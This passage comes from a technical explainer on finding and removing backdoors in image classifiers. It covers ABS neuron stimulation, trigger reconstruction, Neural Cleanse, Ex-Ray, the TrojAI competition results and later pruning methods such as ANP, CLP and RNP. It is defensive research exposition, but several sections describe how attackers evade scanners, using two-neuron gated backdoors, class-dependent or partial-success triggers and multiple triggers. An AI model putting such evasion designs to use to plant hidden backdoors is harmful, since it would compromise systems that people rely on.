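The defender now has a set of functions for every neuron and needs to find the neurons that behave as if they were compromised. Liu and colleagues measure how far stimulation can raise a label's score above its original value on a given picture. They call this the elevation:

elevation = highest value of Z_i(x) − original score of label i

For each neuron and label, they keep only the smallest elevation over all the pictures except those that belong to the label itself. A picture of a car already has a high score for "car", so stimulation may add little there even if "car" is the target label.

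They then rank the neurons by a gap:

gap = smallest elevation for the best label − smallest elevation for the second-best label

The best label is the one whose smallest elevation is largest. A large gap means the neuron raises one label on every picture and no other label nearly as much.

This invented example shows why both steps are necessary. The network has four labels, and the defender has one picture of each. Neuron P is compromised, and its target label is "car". Neuron Q detects wheels, and neuron R detects wings. The table gives the elevations for each neuron's two best labels.

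| Neuron and label | Airplane picture | Bird picture | Car picture | Truck picture | Smallest elevation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, "car" | 6.0 | 7.0 | Skipped | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| P, "truck" | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Skipped | 0.8 |
| Q, "car" | 8.0 | 9.0 | Skipped | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| Q, "truck" | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8.2 | Skipped | 7.5 |
| R, "airplane" | Skipped | 12.0 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 0.5 |
| R, "bird" | 0.3 | Skipped | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

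The gaps are 5.2 for P, 0.5 for Q and 0.3 for R, so the compromised neuron comes first.

If neurons were ranked by average elevation instead of the minimum, R would rank first, because it averages 7.5 for "airplane" while P averages 6.5 for "car". But R has almost no effect on the car picture, perhaps because wings suggest an airplane only when there is sky around them. A backdoor should work on every picture, so taking the minimum rules out R.

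Without the gap, Q would rank above P, because its smallest elevation for "car" is 8.0 and P's is 6.0. But Q raises "truck" almost as much, as expected of a neuron that detects a feature cars and trucks share. Liu and colleagues found a real neuron of this kind in a backdoored network. It was not part of the backdoor, and stimulating it raised the outputs for two labels by similar amounts.

Using more pictures makes it harder for an ordinary neuron to pass the minimum, but a compromised neuron is also dropped from the list if stimulating it has little effect for even one picture. The code Liu published includes a set of ten pictures, one per label, and a larger set of 50 that can make the results more stable.

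The ranking also has a problem with functions whose last segment slopes upwards. These functions have no highest value, so the elevation depends on where the defender stops sampling. This matters most in the last hidden layer, where a label's score is a weighted sum of the activations. Every stimulation function there is a straight line, so any neuron with a positive weight to a label can raise that label's score without limit. Liu and colleagues do not formally define their sampling algorithm, so it is unclear how it handles this case.

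The researchers kept the ten highest-ranked neurons in each model. A clean model also has ten highest-ranked neurons, so being among them is not evidence of a backdoor. Stimulating a neuron can also raise a label's score a lot without changing the network's answer, because another label's score may still be higher.

### The assumptions behind the method

ABS assumes that stimulating one neuron is enough to reveal the backdoor. Liu and colleagues found this held for every backdoored model they studied, but warned that it may not hold for more advanced attacks.

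An attacker could try to make the backdoor depend on two neurons, a and b, that must both be active. A ReLU network can do this by computing the smaller of their activations:

min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

If both neurons are at 0 on a clean picture, raising a alone has no effect at any level, because the two terms cancel. Raising b alone has no effect either, so the defender would find nothing suspicious in that layer.

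But the scanner might still detect the backdoor in the next layer, which needs one neuron that passes on a and another that computes ReLU(a − b). If the defender raises the first neuron's activation and holds the second at 0, the terms no longer cancel and the target label's score rises. To evade the scanner completely, the attacker has to ensure that no single neuron is sufficient in any layer the defender scans.

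Veldanda and Garg built a backdoor that needs two patterns at once, a yellow triangle and a red square. It worked on 99.9% of pictures that contained both, and ABS failed against it. They give no further details of this test. The stimulation may have missed the neurons, or the later attempt to reconstruct the trigger may have failed. They could test ABS on only one of their attacks because the released program worked only for one dataset and one type of network. *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* also reports getting past ABS, with an attack that changes the overall distribution of activations.

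A defender could stimulate groups of neurons instead of single neurons. Liu and colleagues expect this to need little change to the program, but it would greatly enlarge the search. A network with 10,000 neurons has almost 50 million pairs, and groups of three or more would add to that number.

ABS also assumes that the trigger works on pictures of every label. Veldanda, Liu and colleagues (2020) object in *NNoculation* that an attacker can choose a backdoor whose output depends on the class of the input. The spoken-digit backdoor from the fine-pruning experiments works this way. Stimulating a neuron that detects its trigger might raise the score for "four" on a recording of "three", but not on recordings of the other digits. The smallest elevation for "four" would then be close to zero, as it would for every other label.

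Even a backdoor with a single target label may not work on every picture. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker might accept success on, say, 80% of inputs to make the attack harder to notice. If stimulation worked on a random 80% of pictures, its chance of working on all nine pictures in a ten-label test would be 0.8⁹, or about 13%, so the minimum would usually be low and the neuron could drop out of the ranking.

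A related limitation, according to *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), is that the method cannot handle attacks with several triggers for the same target label. Training would then be less likely to represent the backdoor with one neuron, since different triggers could activate different neurons. The stimulation step might still work, because each of those neurons might produce the target label on its own.

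## How a suspect neuron is confirmed, and how well the scanner did

In the second half of ABS, the defender tests each of the ten suspect neurons by looking for a small change to the picture that raises the neuron's activation. If the neuron belongs to a backdoor, adding the trigger is one such change. An ordinary neuron may have looked suspicious only because the defender set it to a value that no real picture produces.

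### Reconstructing a trigger

This search is a form of trigger inversion, which Wang and colleagues used in their pruning method. The defender describes a possible trigger with two arrays of the same size as the picture. The pattern p holds new pixel values, and the mask m controls where they replace the old ones:

x′ = x·(1 − m) + p·m

Here x is a clean picture, and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. The pattern covers the picture where m is 1 and leaves it unchanged where m is 0.

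The defender starts with a random mask and uses gradient descent to adjust m and p in small steps that lower this cost:

cost = w₁·f₂ − w₂·f₁ + w₃·sum(m) − w₄·SSIM(x, x′)

The weights w₁ to w₄ set how much each term counts.

- f₁ is the suspect neuron's activation on the altered picture. Because of the minus sign, raising it lowers the cost.
- f₂ is the change in the activations of the other neurons in the same layer. Keeping it small imitates the stimulation test, in which the defender held those neurons fixed.
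- sum(m) is the size of the trigger. If it exceeds a limit that the defender has chosen, a large extra penalty applies.
- SSIM is a standard measure of how similar two pictures look, on a scale from −1 to 1.

The last term is for triggers that alter the whole picture, such as Instagram filters. A filter changes each pixel by an amount that depends on the picture, so no fixed pattern can reproduce it. Instead, the defender searches for weights that combine the picture with the maximum, minimum and average of the pixels around each point to make a new picture. The SSIM term keeps the new picture from differing too much from the original.

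The search's objective does not include any label's score. If the reconstructed trigger still makes the network output the target label, that is good evidence that the suspect neuron matters, because the search only tried to activate that neuron. But the search pushes the activation as high as it can, rather than to the value at which the stimulation function peaked. In the earlier invented example, the target label's score peaked at an activation of 70 and had fallen back by 90, so a search that went that high would lose the effect.

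### Why ordinary neurons usually fail

Liu and colleagues expect ordinary neurons to fail because these neurons are confounded, meaning that the same parts of the picture influence several of them at once. The defender can set one neuron's activation by hand without changing its neighbours, but changing the picture usually changes the neighbours' activations too.

A linear approximation makes this precise. Suppose the defender changes the picture by a small amount d. Each active neuron's activation then changes by about g·d, where g is the neuron's gradient with respect to the pixels. To raise the suspect s without moving any neighbour j, the defender needs

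g(s)·d > 0 and g(j)·d = 0 for every j

Such a d exists only if g(s) is not a weighted sum of the neighbours' gradients. Suppose a picture has two pixels, the suspect's gradient is (1, 1), and its neighbours' gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The defender can keep both neighbours constant only by leaving both pixels unchanged, so the suspect can't change either. If the suspect also responded to a third pixel that didn't affect its neighbours, the defender could change the suspect alone by changing that pixel. A backdoor neuron is closer to the second case, because training made it respond to the trigger whatever else the picture showed.

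In an example from Liu and colleagues, a backdoored network for handwritten digits had an ordinary neuron and a backdoor neuron with similar stimulation functions, so both became suspects. The researchers then ran all the inputs, including those with the trigger, through the network. The ordinary neuron's activation never exceeded 1.8, which was too low to raise the label's score, while the backdoor neuron's reached 10.4.

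The reconstructed triggers produced a similar difference. In one type of CIFAR-10 network, the triggers increased the activation of backdoor neurons by 102 times its original value, compared with at most 7.6 times for the other suspects. The highest label score rose from 10.0 to 113.2 for the backdoor neurons and from 9.2 to 17.8 for the others.

### Scoring the reconstructed trigger

The defender uses 30% of the available clean pictures to reconstruct the trigger and the rest to test it. The attack success rate of the reverse-engineered trigger (REASR) is the share of test pictures that the reconstructed trigger flips to the target label. Unlike the ordinary attack success rate, REASR doesn't require the attacker's real trigger, so the defender can also calculate it for a model that has no backdoor.

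To decide whether a model is backdoored, the defender compares the REASR of the suspect neurons with that of 100 randomly chosen neurons from the same model. The model counts as backdoored if a suspect's REASR is an outlier. Liu and colleagues reported the raw REASR instead of these verdicts, because the verdicts depend on further settings. Their results therefore show how much REASR differed between backdoored and clean models, but not how many clean models the complete scanner would have flagged.

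The ABS researchers tested their scanner on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, covering seven architectures and six datasets. They had trained 170 of the backdoored models themselves, using nine triggers: five coloured patches, two faint patterns over the picture and two photo filters. The other seven backdoored models came from earlier papers and included Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign networks. They gave ABS one clean picture per label.

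| Task | REASR, backdoored models | Highest REASR, clean models | Number of clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90–100% | 80% | 80 |
| German traffic signs | 93–100% | 65% | 60 |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 90–100% | 20% | 1 |
| Faces | 100% | 10% | 1 |
| Age groups | 100% | 38% | 1 |
| US traffic signs | 77–98% | 5% | 1 |

The lowest score, 77%, was for the bomb sticker, but the clean network for the same task reached only 5%. On CIFAR-10, the worst backdoored result and the best clean one are only ten percentage points apart. The test uses ten pictures in total, so one more flipped picture raises the score by at least that much. Liu and colleagues add that only two of the 20 clean models of one architecture reached 80%, and that most of the others were below 65%.

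They also counted each model's compromised neurons, defined as those among the ten suspects whose REASR was within five points of the model's highest. The average ranged from two in the ImageNet models to eight in the face recognisers. A trigger reconstructed from any one of these neurons consistently flipped the classification of pictures, and reconstructing it from all of them at once worked no better. Removing only the top-ranked neurons might therefore not stop the attack, as in Wang and colleagues' pruning experiments.

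### Comparison with Neural Cleanse

Wang and colleagues' Neural Cleanse also detects backdoors by trigger inversion, but without looking for suspect neurons first. For each label, the defender looks for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign that label to pictures. The pattern should be large for an ordinary label, because it has to overcome the real content of the pictures. A small pattern is enough for the backdoor's target label, because the trigger already overcomes that content. The defender suspects a backdoor if one label needs a much smaller pattern than the rest.

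The search can settle on an ordinary feature instead of the trigger. Liu and colleagues planted a yellow rectangle that made a network output "airplane". Depending on the random starting point, Neural Cleanse found something close to the rectangle 60% of the time and something like a wing the other 40%.

Neural Cleanse also has to repeat its search for every label, which takes a long time when there are thousands of them. ABS reconstructs triggers only for suspect neurons, but it has to stimulate every neuron first.

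| Network | ABS, stimulation | ABS, trigger reconstruction | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 35 s | 80 s | 330 s |
| German traffic signs, ResNet110 | 480 s | 1,100 s | 50,400 s |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 4,320 s | 600 s | Timed out |
| Faces, VGG16 | 18,000 s | 300 s | Unfinished after 96 hours |

Stimulation took 98% of the scanning time for the face recogniser, which has millions of neurons.

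The accuracy of ABS and Neural Cleanse is harder to compare, because Liu and colleagues measured it differently for each. For patches and faint patterns, they list detection rates of 95% to 100% for ABS, but these are average REASR scores. The rates for Neural Cleanse are the share of backdoored models in which it named the correct target label. With one picture per label, as ABS had, that share was 0% to 33% on the networks Neural Cleanse finished scanning. With the full training set, it was usually 60% to 78%. A scanner could have an average REASR of 98% and still flag many clean models. Liu and colleagues reported Neural Cleanse's accuracy on clean models when they varied its settings, but gave no equivalent figure for ABS.

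The size of the triggers also favoured ABS. Most covered about 6% of the picture. On one CIFAR-10 architecture, Neural Cleanse detected every trigger that covered up to 4% of the picture, 40% of those that covered 6%, and none that were larger. ABS had no such cut-off, but it depended on the size limit in its cost function. When the limit was at least as large as the trigger, REASR was 85% or higher. With a limit of 6% and a trigger of 14%, it fell to 33%. The main experiments used a limit of 6%, which was about right for their triggers, but a defender who didn't know the trigger's size would have to guess the limit.

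### Antlers and other natural triggers

Liu and colleagues looked at the reconstructed "triggers" from the clean CIFAR-10 models that had scored high. Two of the triggers resembled antlers and made the networks classify other pictures as deer. Most deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers, so the networks had learned to rely on them. Nobody had planted this behaviour, but adding the pattern to another picture had much the same effect as a backdoor trigger.

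The researchers also scanned 30 models from a public collection, half for estimating age group and half for gender, without knowing whether any had a backdoor. For one age model, the reconstructed trigger made the network assign 88% of 1,000 test pictures to the 25–32 group. The scores for the other age models ranged from 11% to 57%. One gender model reached 86%, but it stood out less because two others scored 80% or more. Liu and colleagues called the age model "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty". They could not tell whether someone had planted a backdoor or the model had learned a feature in ordinary training that acts like one, as with the antlers.

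Natural triggers are a larger problem when the attack affects only one class, because a pattern that has to change only one class is easier to find, whether or not anyone planted it. ABS assumes a trigger that works on every picture, but Liu and colleagues also tried it on a CIFAR-10 network with ten triggers, each of which made the network classify pictures of one class as the next. With five extra pictures per label, ABS found nine of the triggers. But in the clean network, the reconstructed trigger for "deer" flipped all the test pictures, and it again looked like antlers.

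### Attacks designed to evade the scanner

Liu and colleagues also tested three attacks designed to make individual backdoor neurons less conspicuous, considering only attacks that reduced clean accuracy by no more than about three percentage points. These attacks made detection harder, but the scanner detected all the resulting CIFAR-10 models after the researchers increased the number of suspect neurons from 10 to 40.

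With a longer list of suspects, the scanner has to reconstruct more triggers and has more chances to mistake a natural feature for a backdoor. Liu and colleagues did not report how clean models scored with 40 suspects, so the effect on false alarms is unknown.

The researchers expected the scanner to have trouble with backdoors that need several neurons at once. They also expected trouble with complex changes to the picture, because the search for filters covers only simple transformations. They had tested only two filters.

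### False alarms in the TrojAI competition

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, organised TrojAI, a larger test of backdoor scanners. It began in 2020 and ran in rounds. In each round, teams received clean and backdoored models to develop their scanners, then submitted the scanners to a server that ran them on models the teams had not seen.

In the early image rounds, the networks classified artificial traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. The triggers were coloured polygons or Instagram filters, and some affected only one class. There were few classes, but some signs differed only in the central symbol. In one clean model, two classes were both blue octagons. ABS reconstructed a small patch that resembled the second sign's symbol and made the network classify the first sign as the second, so the scanner reported a backdoor.

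Several ABS researchers then developed Ex-Ray to separate natural triggers from planted ones. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) defines a natural trigger as one made of the features that already distinguish the two classes. A planted trigger should contain something else. Ex-Ray therefore starts with a trigger that another scanner has reconstructed and compares two sets of neurons.

The defender starts with pictures of the victim class V, which the trigger affects, and the target class T. They then search one layer for the smallest set of neurons whose activations can switch the network's output between the two classes. Copying these activations from T pictures to V pictures should make the network output T, and copying them the other way should make it output V. The search produces a mask, which gives each neuron a number between 0 and 1. The defender copies the whole activation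 at 1 and mixes it equally with the original at 0.5.

The defender then makes a second mask in the same way, using V pictures with and without the reconstructed trigger. The trigger counts as natural if the masks overlap enough:

sum(min(M₁, M₂)) > β · min(sum(M₁), sum(M₂))

M₁ and M₂ are the two masks, and β is a threshold between 0 and 1. This invented example has five neurons.

| Mask | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Sum |
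|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₁, class V against class T | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| M₂ for a natural trigger | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| M₂ for a planted trigger | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.2 |

The overlap is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 for the natural trigger, which is 100% of the smaller mask, and 0.2 for the planted trigger, or about 9%. If the overlap is too small, the defender also checks whether each mask can replace the other, since two different sets of neurons may represent the same features. A model is clean if all its reconstructed triggers are natural.

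This table gives the results on the models that the organisers released for development. For these tests, the researchers set a large limit on trigger size so that ABS would miss few backdoors, but this also increased its false alarms.

| Round and trigger | Backdoored models found, ABS | Clean models flagged, ABS | Backdoored models found, with Ex-Ray | Clean models flagged, with Ex-Ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
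| 2, polygon | 254 of 276 | 218 of 552 | 198 | 19 |
| 2, filter | 260 of 276 | 293 of 552 | 204 | 32 |
| 3, polygon | 235 of 252 | 208 of 504 | 200 | 46 |
| 3, filter | 213 of 252 | 334 of 504 | 149 | 39 |
| 4, polygon | 137 of 143 | 355 of 504 | 105 | 53 |
| 4, filter | 331 of 361 | 376 of 504 | 242 | 46 |

ABS alone flagged between 39% and 75% of the clean models. Neural Cleanse also flagged 332 of the 552 clean models in round 2. Before round 3, the organisers changed how they trained the models to make natural triggers less common. In round 4, they supplied only two to five clean pictures instead of 10 to 20, which made it easier to find a pattern that happened to change the model's classification of all of them.

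Ex-Ray removed most of the false alarms, but it also rejected some real backdoors. In one backdoored model, the trigger was a red polygon, and the victim and target signs differed mainly in whether their border was red or white. Ex-Ray classified the trigger as natural because it used a feature that already separated the classes. One of the remaining false alarms came from a clean model in which two signs were so similar that an arbitrary small change could turn one into the other. That change did not resemble either sign's features, so Ex-Ray classified it as a planted trigger.

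The organisers' server scored scanners by AUC, among other measures. AUC is the probability that a scanner rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On the unseen models, ABS scored 0.74 in round 2, 0.82 in round 3 and 0.55 in round 4. Adding Ex-Ray raised its AUC to between 0.89 and 0.90 in all three rounds, and the combination ranked first in rounds 2 and 4 at the time of submission.

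The team modified the 2019 scanner for the competition. Liu explains in the notes to his code that they added a loss term that directly raises the target label's score. This probably makes triggers easier to find. But a trigger can now change the label without relying much on the suspect neuron, so finding one is weaker evidence that the neuron belongs to a backdoor.

### The programme's verdict

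*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on TrojAI, describes trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach in the competition. The team from Purdue University, where ABS and Ex-Ray originated, had AUC scores of 0.90 to 0.92 in the first four image rounds. These are the team's overall scores, not one scanner's.

Purdue also developed K-Arm, which does not depend on stimulating neurons. It runs trigger inversion for many labels in short turns, usually giving the next turn to a label whose trigger is small or shrinking quickly. Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with ABS and Neural Cleanse and was slightly more accurate. A defender may therefore be able to choose where to search without first examining every neuron.

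Speed became decisive when the organisers introduced object detectors, which locate and label several things in one picture. Scanners had ten minutes per model, but ABS, Neural Cleanse and similar tools took an average of 50 hours because they had to check many more combinations of objects, labels and positions. A scanner designed for object detectors finished in a few hundred seconds.

Reese and colleagues also warn that trigger inversion assumes a small, consistent trigger, so it can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same label or when the trigger looks like an ordinary part of the data. They treat natural triggers as a security problem too, because an attacker could exploit them as they would a planted backdoor. By that standard, the antler pattern was a real weakness in the clean CIFAR-10 models, even though it was a false alarm for a scanner looking for planted backdoors.

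## Later measures of a backdoored neuron in image classifiers

Fine-pruning looks for neurons that have low activations on clean inputs, and ABS looks for neurons that can make the classifier output one particular label. Between 2021 and 2024, researchers proposed several other ways to rank neurons without reconstructing the trigger. The five methods below are mainly meant to remove backdoors.

Unless stated otherwise, the results are for ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. The attacker usually poisoned about 10% of the training pictures, and the defender usually had 500 clean pictures (1% of the training set).

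### Small changes to a neuron's weights

ABS sets one neuron's activation by hand. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, changed the weights of all the neurons slightly and looked for the changes that did most damage. Their method, ANP, gives each neuron two numbers, δ and ξ, which must lie between −ε and ε. The neuron's activation becomes

activation = ReLU((1 + δ)·w·x + (1 + ξ)·b)

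With ε = 0.4, for example, no weight or bias can change by more than 40%. The defender uses gradient steps to find the values of δ and ξ that cause the most errors on clean pictures.

Wu and Wang tried this on a clean network and two backdoored ones, one whose trigger is a fixed patch and one whose trigger differs from picture to picture. For the same ε, the backdoored networks made more errors than the clean one. In most of their errors, the backdoored networks predicted the target label, even though none of the pictures contained a trigger.

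Their explanation is that the perturbation activates a dormant backdoor neuron. If w·x = 3 and b = −4 on a clean picture, the sum is −1 and the neuron outputs zero. With δ = 0.4 and ξ = −0.4, the sum becomes 4.2 − 2.4 = 1.8, and the neuron is active. If w·x were also negative, scaling both terms by factors between 0.6 and 1.4 couldn't make their sum positive, so changes to earlier layers would have to activate the neuron.

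To choose which neurons to prune, the defender gives each one a mask value m between 0 and 1, which multiplies its weights. All the masks start at 1, and the defender adjusts them to solve

min over m of [ α·L(m·w, b) + (1 − α)·max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b) ]

L is the classification loss on the clean pictures. The first term keeps the masked network accurate, and the second keeps it accurate under the worst perturbation allowed. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. The defender alternates between one step that makes the perturbation more harmful and one step that improves the masks, then prunes every neuron whose mask is below a threshold and does not fine-tune the network afterwards.

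Fitting the masks needs little data because there are few of them. ResNet-18 has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons by Wu and Wang's count.

Many image classifiers also use batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each channel's values to a standard mean and variance, then applies a learned scale and shift. The normalisation would cancel out a perturbation that multiplied a neuron's weights and bias by the same factor, so in these networks ANP perturbs the learned scale and shift instead.

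Wu and Wang tested six attacks, which had success rates between 93% and 100%. ANP reduced these rates to between 0.28% and 3.98% and lowered clean accuracy by an average of 1.47 percentage points. Fine-tuning with a high learning rate weakened the attacks almost as much, but it lowered accuracy by 7.04 points.

### Sensitivity calculated from the weights alone

A trigger is a small change to the picture with a large effect on the output. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, reasoned that a channel that detects the trigger must therefore be unusually sensitive to its input. They measure this with the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which

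‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′

Here g is the function that maps the picture to the channel's output, and L is the largest factor by which g can magnify a change in its input. For a single neuron that takes a weighted sum of its inputs, L is the length of the weight vector. A neuron with weights 3 and 4 has L = √(3² + 4²) = 5, and one with weights 0.6 and 0.8 has L = 1.

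For a channel deep in the network, the exact constant is hard to calculate, but multiplying the constants of the layers along the way gives an upper bound:

L(channel k of layer l) ≤ σ(W_k) · σ(W(l−1)) · … · σ(W(1))

W_k contains the channel's weights, and W(1) to W(l−1) are the weights of the earlier layers. The spectral norm σ is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. ReLU doesn't appear in the formula because it never magnifies a difference. All the channels in a layer share the same earlier layers, so the defender only has to compare their σ(W_k). If batch normalisation follows a convolution, the defender first merges the normalisation's scale into the channel's weights.

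The method, called CLP, prunes a channel if its value is an outlier within its layer:

σ(W_k) > mean + u·s

The mean and the standard deviation s are calculated over all the channels in the layer, and the defender chooses u. In this hypothetical example, the layer has 20 channels and u is 3.

| Values of σ(W_k) | Mean | s | Threshold | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 channels at 1.0, one at 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.87 | 3.8 | The channel at 5.0 |
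| 18 channels at 1.0, two at 5.0 | 1.4 | 1.20 | 5.0 | None |
| 17 channels at 1.0, three at 5.0 | 1.6 | 1.43 | 5.9 | None |

A single sensitive channel exceeds the threshold, but two or three raise the mean and standard deviation so much that none of them does. In any list of numbers, less than 1/(1 + u²) of them lie more than u standard deviations above the mean. With u = 3, CLP therefore always removes less than a tenth of a layer's channels, and it can miss a backdoor that occupies many similar channels.

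Zheng and colleagues checked whether sensitive channels respond to the trigger by running pictures with and without it through a backdoored network and recording how much each channel's activation changed. They call this the trigger-activated change. A defender can't calculate it without the trigger, but researchers can use it as a reference for testing other measures. Most of the channels with the largest change also had abnormally high upper bounds.

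Across seven attacks, CLP reduced the attacks' average success rate from 98.72% to 2.81%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.03% to 93.36%. On Tiny ImageNet, the average success rate fell from 97.47% to 1.89%. The calculation took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor and used no images.

Choosing u is harder without clean pictures, because the defender can't measure how much the pruning reduces accuracy. Zheng and colleagues set u to 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet, and found that the best value for one network, VGG-16, was about 9. They recommend values between 3 and 4 as a general rule, which a defender without clean pictures would have to rely on.

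### Activations that fall into two groups

Later in 2022, Zheng, Tang and colleagues, in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, looked at the values that neurons compute before the ReLU. For most neurons, these values roughly follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, and adding the trigger to the pictures hardly changes it. For a backdoor neuron, triggered pictures form a second bell curve with a different mean. Over a training set with a poisoned share ρ, the neuron's values then follow the mixture

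(1 − ρ)·N(μ, σ²) + ρ·N(μ′, σ′²)

where N stands for a Gaussian with the given mean and variance. The researchers derived two tests from this, which suit defenders with different data.

One is for someone who has trained a network on data that may be poisoned, and still has that data. It uses the differential entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution p is:

h = −∫ p(z)·log p(z) dz

The Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same variance. The defender rescales every neuron's values to a variance of 1 and prunes neurons whose entropy is unusually low for their layer. If a neuron's clean values have mean 0 and variance 1, and 10% of the pictures carry a trigger that moves the mean to 5 on those pictures, the entropy after rescaling is about 1.1, compared with about 1.42 for an ordinary neuron.

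The other test is for someone who has only the finished model and some clean pictures. During training, batch normalisation stores the average mean and variance of each channel, and these averages include the poisoned pictures. The defender calculates the mean and variance again on clean pictures and measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = log(s/σ) + (σ² + (μ − m)²)/(2s²) − 1/2

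μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation on clean pictures, and m and s are the stored values. D is zero when the two pairs match. This table continues the invented example.

| Neuron | Stored mean | Stored variance | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neuron | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Backdoor neuron, 10% of pictures poisoned | 0.5 | 3.25 | 0.28 |
| Backdoor neuron, 1% of pictures poisoned | 0.05 | 1.25 | 0.012 |

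The neuron reacts equally strongly to the trigger in the last two rows, but the mismatch is over 20 times smaller with 1% poison, because the stored values are averages over the whole training set. An attacker who poisons less data therefore leaves less evidence for this test.

With 10% of the training data poisoned, both tests worked well against seven attacks on CIFAR-10. The highest remaining attack success rate was 8.90% after the entropy test and 7.03% after the KL test, and neither test lowered clean accuracy by more than one percentage point. Against three of the attacks, the KL test worked with only ten clean pictures. On Tiny ImageNet, an attack that uses reflections as its trigger still succeeded on 17% of pictures after the entropy test and 24% after the KL test, compared with 81% before, although Zheng and colleagues write that their methods "totally remove the backdoor" on that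 dataset.

### Unlearning clean data and recovering it

The remaining two methods deliberately ruin the network to see how its neurons behave. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, begin by training the suspect network in reverse on 500 clean pictures. Instead of reducing the classification loss L, the defender changes the weights θ to increase it:

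max over θ of L(θ)

This process, called unlearning, stops when clean accuracy has dropped to about 10%, which is what guessing would achieve with ten classes. The defender then freezes the damaged weights θ̂ and tries to recover the lost accuracy. They may now change only one number per filter, a mask m between 0 and 1 that scales the whole filter:

min over m of L(m·θ̂)

The defender suspects the filters whose masks end up near zero and prunes them from the original, undamaged network.

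Li and colleagues argue that unlearning mostly destroys the neurons that handle clean features and leaves the backdoor neurons intact. Since the defender can't restore individual weights during recovery, the network has to reuse its backdoor neurons for clean features, and the masks show which neurons it reuses. A simpler explanation is that, after unlearning, the network tends to give every clean picture the backdoor's target label. The masks start at 1 and can only shrink, so they can recover accuracy only by suppressing harmful filters, which are likely to be the ones that push the network towards that label.

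Unlearning and recovery are both necessary. When Li and colleagues skipped the unlearning, the patch attack still succeeded 100% of the time. When they pruned the unlearned network without the recovery step, the attack disappeared, but clean accuracy fell to 40.5%.

With both steps, reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) reduced the average success rate across 12 attacks from 96.34% to 5.03%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.54% to 92.18%. In the same tests, the average success rate was 14.25% after ANP and 56.45% after fine-pruning. RNP and ANP differed most on an attack whose poisoned pictures are optimised to share features with clean pictures of another class. That attack's success rate was 74.75% after ANP and 1.80% after RNP.

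Li and colleagues also recorded how the patch attack weakened as they pruned more neurons.

| Neurons pruned | 0 | 5 | 11 | 23 | 41 | 75 | 178 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 100% | 100% | 95.5% | 81% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Clean accuracy | 93.4% | 93.4% | 92.8% | 92.8% | 92.2% | 91.2% | 86.9% |

The attack still worked after the researchers removed the 23 most suspicious neurons, but it failed by the time they had removed 41. Either several neurons could carry the backdoor, as in Wang and colleagues' pruning experiments, or the masks ranked some of the important neurons too low.

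More clean data can make RNP worse. When Li and colleagues increased the defender's data from 1% to 10% of the training set, clean accuracy fell from almost 90% to below 30% against two attacks whose triggers cover the whole image. They suspect that these triggers are easy to confuse with clean features, and that further unlearning therefore leads the defender to prune ordinary neurons.

### Weight changes during unlearning

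The last method, two-stage backdoor defence (TSBD), uses the same unlearning step but measures changes in the weights directly. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* compares unlearning the same backdoored networks with clean pictures and with triggered ones. Largely the same neurons changed most in both cases. A defender without the trigger can't unlearn with triggered pictures, but this correlation suggests that unlearning with clean ones is a good substitute.

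The score of a neuron, called its neuron weight change (NWC), is the sum of the changes in its weights:

NWC = Σ |weight after unlearning − weight before unlearning|

For example, if a neuron's three weights go from 0.5, −0.2 and 1.0 to 0.1, −0.3 and 1.6, its NWC is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 1.1.

The defender selects the 15% of neurons with the highest scores. From all of these neurons' weights combined, the defender takes the 70% that changed most and sets them to zero in the original network. This does less damage than pruning whole neurons. When the TSBD team removed just enough to bring the patch attack's success rate to zero, clean accuracy was 80.94% with this approach and 69.53% with whole-neuron pruning.

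Accuracy of about 81% is still too low, so the defender fine-tunes the network on clean pictures. Ordinary fine-tuning partly restored the backdoor. Against an attack with a different faint pattern for each picture, the success rate rose from 0% back to 7.6%. The TSBD team had noticed that neurons in backdoored networks have larger gradients than those in clean networks, so they added a penalty on the size of the gradient:

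loss = L + λ·‖∇L‖

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. With it, the success rate rose to only 1.66%.

TSBD needs more data than the other methods. Its defender had 5% of the dataset. Across eight attacks on PreAct-ResNet18, it reduced the average attack success rate from 97.29% to 2.18%, while clean accuracy rose from 91.34% to 91.70%.

### What the measures have in common

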